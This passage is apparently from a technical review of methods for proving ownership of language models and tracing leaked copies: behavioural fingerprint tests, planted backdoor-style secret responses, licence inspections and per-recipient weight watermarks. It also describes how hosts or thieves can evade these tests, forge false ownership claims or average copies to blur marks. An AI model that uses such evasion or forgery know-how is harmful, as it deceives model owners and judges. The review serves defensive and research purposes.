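Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the tester on two benchmarks, with more than 600 models from Hugging Face that range from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. One benchmark has ten popular base models and ten derivatives of each. The other has smaller models, including 57 base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known parent. For each suspect model, the tester had to pick the parent from all the base models or report that it had found none. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parents (its recall, or detection rate).

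These results depended heavily on using all the base models in the benchmark as controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the first benchmark and below 10% in the second, which includes specialised models for fields such as medicine and programming. A general-purpose control agrees with a medical model less often than another medical model would, so using it for comparison makes ordinary similarities between medical models look suspicious.

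Sending more prompts does not solve this problem. In the second benchmark, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample makes smaller gaps significant, including gaps not caused by copying. In the example with the eleventh control, about 13,000 prompts would make the 1-point gap significant.

When the verifier suspected one particular parent, precision was close to 100%. That is probably too favourable for a real dispute, because the researchers chose the wrong parents at random, whereas a provider usually accuses a service because it already resembles the provider's own. The 90–95% figure is also too high for a search of a whole platform. About 72% of the suspects in the second benchmark had a parent among the candidates, but if a provider searched a platform for copies of one model, a far smaller share of the models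 it checked would be copies.

A verifier can use fewer queries by choosing better prompts. When the researchers drew 64 candidate prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the known models, 500 prompts were as effective as 3,000. But the p-values then lose their theoretical guarantee, because the prompts are no longer independent.

### Longer answers

Most services pick tokens at random, and reasoning models write long answers in which one early choice can change everything that follows. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier tests weakened as this randomness increased. Two answers from the same model may share few words, but the model would give both a similar pattern of probabilities, and a derived model's answers should fit that pattern too.

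Their verifier therefore sends the suspect about 20 ordinary problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It calculates the probability of each token in the answers under the provider's model and under three unrelated reference models. A small neural network, trained in advance on answers from these four models, converts the probabilities into a score for how much closer the suspect is to the provider's model than to the references. The verifier needs the weights of the provider's model and the references, but only text from the suspect.

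With the threshold set to flag 3% of unrelated models, the test recognised 89–93% of the derivatives of three reasoning models. Four earlier tests recognised between 33% and 76%. Recognition rates for ordinary chat models ranged from 54% for Llama 3.1-8B to 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning and merging obscured the pattern more than quantisation did. A 3% false-positive rate is much too high for searching a platform, and Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as supporting evidence, not as proof.

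### Multiple-choice questions with a planned wrong answer

A verifier can also use multiple-choice questions instead of free text. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) start with an exam question that the provider's model answers with, say, B. They pick another answer to which the model assigns a very low probability, say D, and use the model's weights to search for a string of tokens that, placed before the question, makes the model answer D. The verifier prepares 20 such prompts, sends them to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the planned answer.

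The search fits each string to one model. The string often works on fine-tuned derivatives too, because they inherit much of that model's behaviour, but it should have little effect on unrelated models. The search stops as soon as the provider's model switches firmly to the planned answer, because stronger strings began to change unrelated models' answers as well.

The method needs full access to the provider's own model but only 20 text queries to the suspect model. Wu and colleagues measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model (0.5 is chance). The AUC averaged 0.986 over four source models, with 0.944 for Llama 3-8B and 1.0 for the other three. The best of three earlier methods averaged 0.913.

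A high AUC still leaves individual verdicts uncertain. Derivatives of Llama 3 gave the planned answer 45% of the time on average, and unrelated models 29%, or about nine and six times in 20 questions. If the questions are independent, an unrelated model with a 29% rate has about a 9% chance of giving nine or more planned answers. Each source was also compared with only eight to eleven unrelated models. Even if a test perfectly separates derivatives from nine unrelated models, its true false-positive rate could be almost 30%.

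A match may also have a cause other than copied weights. The researchers took a Llama 2 model, which shared no weights with Mistral, and trained it on 2,472 answers from a Mistral model to ordinary multiple-choice questions. With Mistral's secret prompts, the AUC for telling this model apart from unrelated ones rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 after.

### Traces of the training order

Similar training data caused the false match between the two Pythia models. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this error by using the order of the training data instead of its content.

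Developers usually shuffle their training data at random. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so a derivative of the provider's model should assign slightly higher probability to text that came late in the provider's training. An unrelated model should not show this pattern, even if its developer trained it on the same documents, because the training order would be different.

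The verifier takes a random sample of sequences from the training data. For each sequence xᵢ, which the provider's model saw at step tᵢ, it calculates

dᵢ = log p_suspect(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ),

where the reference is a model known to be independent of the provider's. Subtracting its value removes much of the variation that arises because some texts are easier to predict than others. The verifier then measures the rank correlation between dᵢ and tᵢ. If the provider shuffled the data properly, the resulting p-value is exact, as in the shuffling test for weights, and doesn't depend on a choice of controls.

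The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a very large sample. In a sample of n sequences, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 is therefore about three standard errors from zero with 100,000 sequences, and ten with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. They used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and between one and five million for OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three worst results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting general text. The test also found an apparent labelling error. A Pythia model that EleutherAI had described as trained on data without duplicates matched the training order of the full collection, with a p-value of about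 10⁻⁶⁰.

These experiments used the exact probabilities that each model gave to the text, but many hosted services return only answers. With those services, the verifier can send the beginning of each sequence and check whether the suspect model continues it correctly. With three million beginnings and one answer to each, this method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. The researchers estimate that a typical test would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but their calculation implies 56 million requests, which a host would almost certainly notice.

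The provider must also have recorded the order of its training data and be willing to show that record to whoever judges the dispute. Many companies keep their training data secret for commercial or copyright reasons, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Researchers also looked for traces of the training order in text that a suspect had already published, without sending any queries. One method counts phrases that the text shares with earlier and later training data, but it needed at least several hundred thousand tokens, far more than most social media accounts produce. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the provider's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model fits the text better than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median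 p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

The four tests make very different demands on the verifier:

| Test | What the verifier needs besides the suspect's answers | Queries to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token comparison | Answers from the suspected parent and suitable controls | 3,000, or about 500 selected prompts |
| Probabilities of longer answers | Weights of the provider's model and of reference models | About 20 |
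| Planned wrong answers | Weights of the provider's model | 20 |
| Training order | Ordered training data and an independent reference model | Millions, if the host returns only text |

None of the four studies tested a model with more than 20 billion parameters, so their error rates may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### The host controls the answers

A verifier with query access depends on the host, which may be the party it suspects. The host can put hidden instructions before every prompt, make the answers more random, rewrite them before sending them, or close the verifier's account. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the host does not try to evade the test, and Yang and colleagues leave deliberate evasion to future work.

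Even an honest service can weaken the evidence. Wu and colleagues tested a protected Llama 3 model through the commercial service OpenRouter, and it gave the planned answer only 29% of the time. Three unrelated models gave that answer between 0% and 12% of the time. The protected model still ranked first, but the signal was much weaker than in most of the laboratory tests.

Two studies from 2026 examine hosts that cheat on purpose. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that a host could sometimes pass off a small language model as a larger one, though its success varied widely between tests. Statistically comparing the two models' answers was usually the most reliable way to detect this.

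*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers whose host secretly alters them. To detect this with few queries, the owner uses test images whose labels are more likely than those of ordinary images to change when the model changes. But this sensitivity also helps the host recognise the test images. If their labels change more often than those of ordinary images by a margin Δ, the host can tell the two kinds apart with an accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, averaged equally over both kinds. For the most sensitive of five published designs, Δ was about 0.42, which guarantees an accuracy of at least about 71%.

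Detectors built for a known design did much better, with an average AUC of at least 0.989 for all five. A host that recognises a test can answer it from a saved copy of the original model. Against such a host, the sensitive images needed more queries than ordinary images would have. Hoque and colleagues also tried to make the test images less conspicuous, but this made them less sensitive or harder to produce.

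In both studies, the host misstates which model it is serving and cheats by faking a match, whereas someone running a stolen copy wants to avoid one. Avoiding a match is probably easier, because the thief only has to make the copy answer the verifier's prompts differently from its parent, without reproducing any particular model's habits. The success rates for imitation are therefore a poor guide to how often a thief would escape detection. They do confirm that two models can answer alike without sharing weights, so matching behaviour alone doesn't prove theft.

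The formula for sensitive queries does not carry over directly either, because an owner checking for alterations wants answers that change when the model changes, while a provider looking for stolen copies wants answers that survive fine-tuning. But recognising a test helps a thief just as much, because the thief can answer those queries with an unrelated model. A filter can pick out the unnatural fragments in the strings that Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting uses. Wu and colleagues made the fragments less conspicuous by scattering them among natural-sounding phrases in the question, which preserved most of the signal. Ordinary unfinished sentences attract less attention individually, but a verifier needs hundreds or thousands of them.

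Keeping the prompts secret also helps. When the researchers gave an attacker half of the test prompts, further training removed the planned answers to those prompts. The scattered versions that the attacker had not seen still worked at least 70% of the time. A verifier should therefore hold back some prompts for a second test.

A negative result is only weak evidence that the host is innocent, because the host may be evading the test. A positive result can justify demanding the suspect model's weights, which the verifier can then test without relying on the host's answers.

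## Planting secret responses before release

Before releasing a model, a provider can plant secret responses in it instead of searching for a trait the model already has. Copies usually inherit these responses, and an unrelated model is unlikely to give them. The verifier needs only query access and the list of secrets.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose secret prompts and an answer to each that other models would be unlikely to give.
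2. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples so that the rest of its behaviour changes little.
3. Check that the planted answers appear and that the model still does well on standard benchmarks.
4. Publish a hash of the prompts and answers, which fixes their date without revealing them, and release the model.
5. Later, send the prompts to a suspect model and count the matches. Claim a copy only if the count reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

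Prompts that do less harm to the model can be easier to detect. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 1,024 responses in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that ranged from plain English to strings of random tokens. The random strings lowered benchmark scores the least because they look nothing like what real users type, but this also makes them easy for a host to recognise and block. Plain English prompts attract no attention, but they lowered scores noticeably because the model had to learn strange answers to normal questions.

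### From image classifiers to language models

Adi and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2018. They borrowed it from the backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger changes its output. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the owner collects pictures unlike those the classifier is meant for, gives each a random wrong label and trains the classifier on them. A copy of the classifier will then repeat these mistakes.

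*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* brought the technique to text generators in 2024. Its ten secret prompts were jumbles of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, each followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten had the same answer, the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set had only 60 items, made up of the ten secret pairs and 50 ordinary examples, and a 13-billion-parameter model learned it in under a minute on one processor. The method worked on 11 models, and the planted answers survived later fine-tuning on other data. But a host that saw a single leaked pair could disable all ten by blocking the shared answer.

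### Answers chosen by a hash

When the provider makes up both the prompts and the answers, a court has to trust that it didn't pick pairs the suspect model would have produced anyway. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, let a hash choose the answers. The provider writes a set Q of ten questions and a list R of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". For each question qᵢ it computes

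Hᵢ = hash(qᵢ, Q, R).

The last byte of Hᵢ is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the reply from the list. Since all ten questions go into every hash, changing a comma in one of them changes the answers to all ten. Anyone who later receives Q and R can recompute the answers.

Suppose the verifier requires at least three matches out of ten. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching on each question, the probability of exactly three matches is

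120 × (1/256)³ × (255/256)⁷ ≈ 0.00000696,

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three questions out of ten. Adding the much smaller probabilities of four or more brings the total to about 7 in a million. The figure doesn't depend on the suspect model's habits. Even a model that began every reply with "Sure" would match each question with a probability of only 1 in 256, because the hash in effect assigns the answers at random.

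Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches for a model to pass. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 256 chance of matching on each question, it would pass about 7 times in 10,000. They use a lower chance of 1 in 1,000 per question, based on measurements of models without planted responses, and calculate that an unrelated model would pass 4.48 times in 100,000.

A host's hidden instructions, such as "always answer like a pirate", may stop a model from giving its planted answer. In the researchers' tests, an instruction to be courteous cut the probability of the answer planted by Instructional Fingerprinting to below 4%. They therefore train the model to give the planted answers under many different instructions, and with random tokens before and after the question. After this training, the probability of the planted answer stayed above 99% for random-token questions under all seven instructions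 tested, and averaged 82.8% for natural questions. The largest loss on any benchmark was 6.2%, in school mathematics.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered detection strength by less than 2.5 percentage points. Rewording the prompts before they reached the model lowered it from 99% to 79%. Rewording the answers lowered it to 20%, or two answers in ten, which just satisfies the researchers' rule but would fail a stricter rule of three in ten.

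Fine-tuning had less predictable effects. Some fine-tuned models gave two correct answers in the first round of questions, but one needed up to 25 rounds to do so with 99% probability. Repeating the questions also gives an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. If each of its answers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, the probability that it matches on at least two of the ten questions over 25 rounds, not necessarily in the same round, is about 2.4%. That is more than 500 times the probability for one round. A verifier should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and calculate the false-positive rate for that number.

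### Planting thousands of responses

A provider that plants only ten secret responses may soon run out, because it has to reveal some of them to prove its case, and other hosts can then block the prompts that trigger them. Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each prompt works only once. A provider that expects many disputes therefore needs thousands of responses, and even more if it wants a different set in each recipient's copy.

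They plant answers that are unusual but still sensible, so that the model has less to unlearn. For each prompt, they rank the possible next tokens by the probability that the original model gives them. They skip the top tokens that together account for at least 80% of the probability, then pick one of the next three at random. If the top six probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, the first three add up to 0.82, so the planted answer is the fourth, fifth or sixth token. In practice, the original model gave the planted answers an average probability of 1.4%.

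Two precautions limit the damage from training. A quarter of the training data is text the original model wrote, and after every training step the weights move three-quarters of the way back towards their original values.

The researchers planted 24,576 responses in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss in performance on a standard set of benchmarks. Earlier methods could plant at most a few hundred before performance fell significantly. To test whether planted responses survive fine-tuning, the researchers planted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. More than 60% of the planted responses still worked.

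Sensible answers are easier to match by accident, so the verifier has to ask more questions. Since the choice among three tokens is random and secret, no unrelated model can be expected to match more than a third of the time. For M prompts, k candidate tokens and a threshold of m matches, the false-positive rate is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With 300 prompts, three candidates and a threshold of 150, this comes to about 6 in 100 million. A copy that kept 60% of its planted responses would give about 180 matches, 30 above the threshold.

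### Enforcing a licence with planted responses

A large stock of secret prompts also makes routine inspections possible. OML 1.0 (short for "open, monetizable, loyal"), which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses planted responses to enforce a licence. A company that wants to host the model receives the weights, signs an agreement and pays a deposit. It must then get permission from a central platform for each query it answers, so that the owner can charge for use. Inspectors pose as customers and send the secret prompts. If a host returns a planted response without permission for that query, it has used the model without paying and can lose its deposit.

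This arrangement relies on the risk of being caught, since it does not physically stop anyone from running the model. If a host hides 10% of its queries and 60% of the planted responses still work, each inspection has a 6% chance of exposing the host, and 50 inspections together have about a 95% chance. The inspectors' prompts have to look ordinary so that the host cannot tell inspectors from customers. A single match is too little evidence for a penalty, because the host could have used another model that happened to give the same answer.

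The owner can use the deposit only against hosts that signed the agreement. Someone who obtained a leaked copy has paid no deposit, so the owner would have to find and sue them.

### When the host alters the answers

Exact matching fails if the host changes a word or two before sending an answer. *iSeal*, a method published in 2026 by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, is designed to handle a host that does this and also shares any prompts it discovers with other thieves.

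In this scheme, a registration authority chooses a secret key and some ordinary texts. The key determines an encoder, a small program that turns each text into an unreadable string. The provider trains its model to recover the original text from the string. In a dispute, a judge encodes one of the texts, sends the string to the suspect model and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. Only a model trained with that encoder should be able to recover the text. The thief never receives the encoder, because it is not part of the model.

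Two features help the test work even when answers have been altered. The judge accepts a close match instead of requiring identical wording. The model also encodes its answer with a Reed-Solomon code, which adds symbols calculated from the message so that a decoder can correct errors. In the standard version, ten added symbols are enough to correct any five wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues report that verification succeeded on all 12 models they tried, including after word deletions, synonym replacement and paraphrasing. Training the models to forget a revealed pair did not remove the other pairs, whereas the two older methods they tested lost most of their planted responses within a few rounds. Planting the responses lowered three models' scores on a standard language benchmark by one to three percentage points, but Mistral-7B's score fell from 64% to 55%.

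The strings are still easy to spot, so a host could refuse to answer anything that looks like one. The judge and the registration authority must also be trustworthy, because both hold the secrets.

### A pattern spread over a whole subject

All these methods depend on special prompts. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposed PROSE, which instead plants a habit that appears in answers to ordinary questions about one subject, such as mathematics.

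The habit concerns how the model phrases its conclusions. Sun and colleagues describe each sentence by its abstract meaning representation, a diagram of its concepts and how they relate, and replace particular names and numbers with placeholders. "Adding the two bills gives 40 dollars" and "The sum of both distances comes to 12 miles" might share a structure, while "So the answer is 40" would have a different one. The provider keeps a private list of structures, has another language model write solutions that end in sentences with those structures, and discards any whose conclusion doesn't fit. It then trains its own model on the remaining solutions and an equal number of ordinary examples.

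To test a suspect model, the verifier asks 100 new questions on the subject. A language model, helped by a program that analyses the sentences, judges whether each conclusion has one of the secret structures. From tests on models without the habit, Sun and colleagues estimate that an innocent model matches at most 2.95% of the time. For a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, the threshold is

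100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5,

which they round up to 22, and the suspect must exceed it.

PROSE planted the habit in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. It then identified each model under all 19 test conditions, 57 cases in total, which included compression, different instructions and reworded answers. Without these changes, 96 to 100 of each planted model's 100 answers to mathematics questions had a secret structure. None of the three original models triggered a false alarm, but three models are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The calculated limit on that rate holds only if other models without the habit phrase their conclusions much as the control models did.

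Benchmark scores did not fall overall, and one model's accuracy in school mathematics rose from 56% to 65%. That model had just been trained on worked solutions from another model, which probably explains the gain and could hide some harm from the planted responses. Most of these benchmarks used only 100 questions, too few to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on the same models. The table shows how often each method still identified its model. The first four tests used three models, and the fine-tuning test used one model and four datasets.

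| Change to the model or its text | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | Scalable Fingerprinting | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Half the weights removed (Wanda method) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Answers translated and translated back | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
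| Further fine-tuning | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In Sun and colleagues' tests, Scalable Fingerprinting failed after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, whereas Nasery and colleagues found a survival rate of over 60%. Both groups used Alpaca, one of the four datasets, but Sun and colleagues planted only 1,024 responses, in a smaller model, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of all the weights. The disagreement suggests that survival depends heavily on how the provider plants the responses, so a provider should test its own model before relying on published rates.

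Deliberate attacks can weaken detection more than routine changes to a model do. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), attacks on a model with 16 responses planted using Scalable Fingerprinting eliminated detection while reducing the model's usefulness by less than 5%. Sun and colleagues did not test PROSE against an attacker who knows or has partly guessed its secret structures, and they leave this to future work.

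PROSE can also survive distillation, because anyone who collects the model's answers on the chosen subject also collects the secret structures in them. Sun and colleagues trained new models on 1,000 examples that mixed the marked model's answers to mathematics questions with general instruction data. When mathematics made up 5% of the examples, the new model used a secret structure in 57 of 100 answers, well above the threshold. The figure settled at around 90 with larger shares, and the test found nothing when the examples included no mathematics. Chain & Hash, Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting failed at every share of mathematics, as expected if the copier never sends the secret prompts.

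This makes a positive result harder to interpret. A match with Chain & Hash points to copied weights, whereas a match with PROSE could come from copied weights or from training on the provider's answers. Copying weights and training on answers may breach different licence terms. Someone could also have trained on marked answers found online without knowing their source.

### False accusers

So far the provider has been honest and the host dishonest. Liu and colleagues reverse these roles in their study of false claims, asking whether a dishonest accuser could "prove" ownership of a model that somebody else trained independently.

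A timestamped hash prevents the simplest fraud, in which an accuser studies a rival's finished model, finds prompts with unusual answers and claims to have planted them. The hash must cover the accuser's own model, the prompts and the answers, and it must predate the rival's model.

A dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that will work against models nobody has trained yet. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. Pictures made to fool one classifier often fool others trained on similar data, even if the developers had no contact. The accuser can therefore train its own classifier, prepare pictures that mislead it, and register them as secret prompts, with the wrong labels as the planted answers. When an independent company later releases a classifier that makes the same mistakes, the accuser has correctly dated evidence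 against it. The timestamp shows that the evidence came first, but not that the mistakes are unique to the accuser's model.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 16 ownership tests for classifiers, including the one by Adi and colleagues, and found that all of them shared this weakness. Their false claims against five well-known tests succeeded in realistic settings, both on models trained on two standard image collections and on the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

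Their experiments used images, but the reasoning applies to language models too. An accuser could register questions that sound obscure but that most models answer the same way. Nasery and colleagues' limit on false positives relies on the provider having chosen each answer at random, which a judge who sees only the finished list can't confirm.

Chain & Hash makes cheating harder because the accuser can't choose the answers directly, but the accuser can still choose the questions. It could start with ten that many models answer with phrases from the list, then reorder them until the hash happens to assign three of them their usual answers. With a 7 in a million chance per attempt, this would take about 143,000 attempts on average, or a few seconds of computing. Russinovich and colleagues call forgery infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten answers is 1 in 256¹⁰, but their rule requires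 only two to match.

A registry could close this gap by adding a random number to the hash after the provider submits its questions and before it trains the model. The provider could not then try out different versions. iSeal offers similar protection because the authority, not the provider, chooses the key and the texts.

The judge can also test the accuser's prompts on several models that can't be copies of the accuser's model. If those models also give the "planted" answers, the evidence is worthless. This test is easy to run for language models because many are publicly available, but the judge has to include models trained on data similar to the suspect's, for the same reason as in the comparison of next tokens.

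*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) guards against false ownership claims by requiring a model's outputs to match a signature that the owner registered in advance. It works with image classifiers and does not alter the model, so it is a model fingerprint, not a planted response. The signature might be a company logo reduced to a 16-by-16 grid of black or white squares, or 256 bits. The owner slightly changes a set of test images until the model's outputs, converted to bits by a fixed rule, reproduce the logo. A suspect model passes the test if no more than 31.6% of its bits are wrong. Random outputs would get about half wrong and would pass less than once in a billion attempts.

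In their experiments, Shao and colleagues recognised all 48 copied or derived models, none of which had more than 22.7% of the bits wrong. They found no false matches in 144 comparisons with unrelated models, whereas two earlier tests wrongly linked 30.6% and 39.6% of these pairs. Dishonest accusers can find enough images that make unrelated models agree on a wrong label, but making them agree on 256 particular bits is much harder. When the researchers played this role and tuned the images on unrelated models as well, the error rates of the independent models hardly changed. This is experimental evidence, not proof, because the one-in-a-billion figure assumes that nobody has tuned the images to make unrelated models match.

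Two honest companies can also have valid claims to the same model. Suppose one company publishes a model with planted responses, and a second fine-tunes it, adds its own responses and publishes the result. A third company then copies the second model. The copy may contain both sets of responses. Russinovich and colleagues determine whose claim is older by testing the earlier releases. The second company's model contains both sets, but the first company's model contains only its own, because it was finished before the second set was planted. The first company therefore has the older claim, though its licence may have allowed everything the other two did.

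## Tracing a leaked copy to its recipient

Users soon suspected that Miqu, the model leaked on Hugging Face in January 2024, came from Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes Arthur Mensch confirming this. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called the leaked version "quantised (and watermarked)". He also said Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, which explains why Zhu and colleagues' test found Miqu and Llama 2 related.

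Mensch did not say how Mistral had identified the source. If each customer's copy had its own mark, the mark would have identified the customer, but not a particular employee. If every copy had the same mark, Mistral must have found the customer in some other way, perhaps from download logs or a confession. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Might consider attribution*, one commenter wrote that Mistral had given some partners a quantised version, though nobody from Mistral confirmed this in the thread. If the commenter was right, the leaker may have uploaded the file unchanged.

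If a copy leaks, a company with only a few early customers can question each of them, but this is harder after a wider release. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days, according to *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Proving that the files were Meta's would not have shown which researcher had shared them. To identify the source of a leak like this, a provider has to put a different mark in each recipient's copy before delivery and record who received which copy.

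Recipient marks are of little use for anonymous downloads, because the register would link each mark to a throwaway email address or to nobody. Many open licences let users pass the model on, so there may be no breach to trace. One person could also download several copies under different names and combine them to make the marks harder to read.

### Reordering the weights

Someone who copies a model can reorder its hidden units or rotate its attention matrices without changing its answers. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same operations to mark copies. For each layer, the provider makes a secret, numbered list of allowed orderings. The recipient's identification number determines which ordering each layer of their copy gets.

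Suppose each layer has four allowed orderings, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. A recipient whose number begins 1001 gets ordering 10 in the first layer and ordering 01 in the second. With 16 orderings (4 bits) at two places in each of 32 layers, a copy carries 2 × 32 × 4 = 256 bits, enough to number about 10⁷⁷ copies uniquely.

The provider needs the leaked weights and its original weights to read the mark. The provider applies every allowed ordering to each original layer and notes which result is closest to the leaked layer.

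In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues combined reordering with rotation and with rescaling, which multiplies some weights and divides others to compensate. With 256 choices at each place, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model could carry 160 bytes (1,280 bits). The mark survived the removal of half the weights. When the weights were rounded to 3 bits, a full reading still recovered more than 99% of the bytes.

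However, a recipient who knows the method can reorder, rotate and rescale the weights again without harming the model. The provider could still recognise the model as its own, but could not tell whose copy it was. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore puts the mark in the product of the query and key matrices, which rotation does not change. This mark has to change the product, so the copies no longer behave identically.

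### Swapping marked components

*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* changes the model's behaviour, so the provider can read the mark by sending prompts. It adds a small module with several branches to the model and trains two versions of each branch. One version has a planted response, such as answering "Yes." when the prompt contains a certain string, and the other does not. Each branch represents one bit, and the provider assembles a recipient's copy by choosing one version of every branch. With 28 branches there are about 268 million combinations.

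The researchers tested 1,000 copies of each model and identified every recipient correctly. After fine-tuning, more than 99% of the bits were still correct. At 99%, about a quarter of 28-bit marks would contain at least one wrong bit, if errors are independent. With only 1,000 recipients and 268 million possible marks, a misread mark would almost always still be closest to the right recipient's. If the provider had issued every possible mark, each misreading would identify an innocent recipient.

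*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also assembles each copy from components trained in advance, but merges them into the model's attention weights. Secret prompts then change which feed-forward blocks the model uses. If the provider has access to the weights, it can observe those choices directly, and up to 100% of copies were traced correctly this way. If it can only query the model, it uses the probabilities of the output tokens instead, and at least 98.8% of traces were correct.

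### Generating the weight changes

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second neural network to produce the marks. The provider gives this network a sentence of the form "If you received message X, then you output Y", where Y can be a recipient's name or number. The network returns small weight changes, which the provider adds to the model. Since X and Y can be almost any text, the number of possible marks has no fixed limit.

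The researchers tried 300 new marks on each of 15 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and between 96% and 100% of the marks worked. But their standard for success was low. A mark counted as working if the secret message made the answers significantly more similar to Y than a prompt without the message did (p < 0.05), even if Y never appeared. They also don't report testing whether one recipient's message affects another recipient's copy, which a provider would need to know before accusing anyone.

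Rounding the weights to 8 bits made little difference. The marks lowered scores on the question-answering benchmark OpenBookQA for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 5.5 percentage points.

The table compares the three approaches. The times for reordering are the sums of the three marking steps.

| Method | One-off training | Time to make each copy | What the verifier needs | Survival after fine-tuning |
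|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | None | About 14 seconds (7 billion parameters) or 2.7 minutes (70 billion) | Leaked weights and the original | All bytes, in one fine-tuned copy |
| *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* | 2.2 hours for 28 bits in Llama 2-7B | 4.43 milliseconds | Query access | More than 99% of bits |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 to 120 hours on one graphics processor | One run of the generator | Query access | 146 of 150 marks |

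### When recipients combine their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see where the weights differ, and they can average the weights to blur the marks. Suppose their marks are 0110 and 0011. The marks agree in the first and third positions, so the average should still read 0 and 1 there. In the other two positions the signal is halfway between 0 and 1, and the detector could read either. If it reads 0010 and that is a third recipient's mark, the provider will accuse an innocent recipient.

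Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, found that averaging two colluders' image models gave a model that still produced good pictures, but their marks matched neither colluder well. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports false attributions for mixtures of marked recordings. The attackers know other users' marks and use them to choose the proportions of the mixture, which can then carry the mark of someone outside the group.

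*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* has a defence against recipients who exchange parts of their copies. The provider adds random numbers R to the base weights W and subtracts them from the marked module M, so that each copy is

(W + R) + (M − R).

A module from another copy has a different R, which no longer cancels. When the researchers swapped branches between two copies of a small language model, its score on a multiple-choice benchmark fell from 71.5 to 30.1. They did not test averaging. According to this formula, averaging both parts of two whole copies would give

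W + (R₁ + R₂)/2 + (M₁ + M₂)/2 − (R₁ + R₂)/2 = W + (M₁ + M₂)/2,

so the random numbers would cancel again and the model would probably still work.

### Collusion-resistant codes

Researchers studied collusion in marked films and music long before language models. They designed codes that can identify at least one colluder from a combined copy. These codes depend on the marking assumption. As *The Blob* (2020) explains it, wherever all the colluders' copies have the same symbol, the combined copy must have it too. The colluders can't detect the mark in those positions, so they can't change it.

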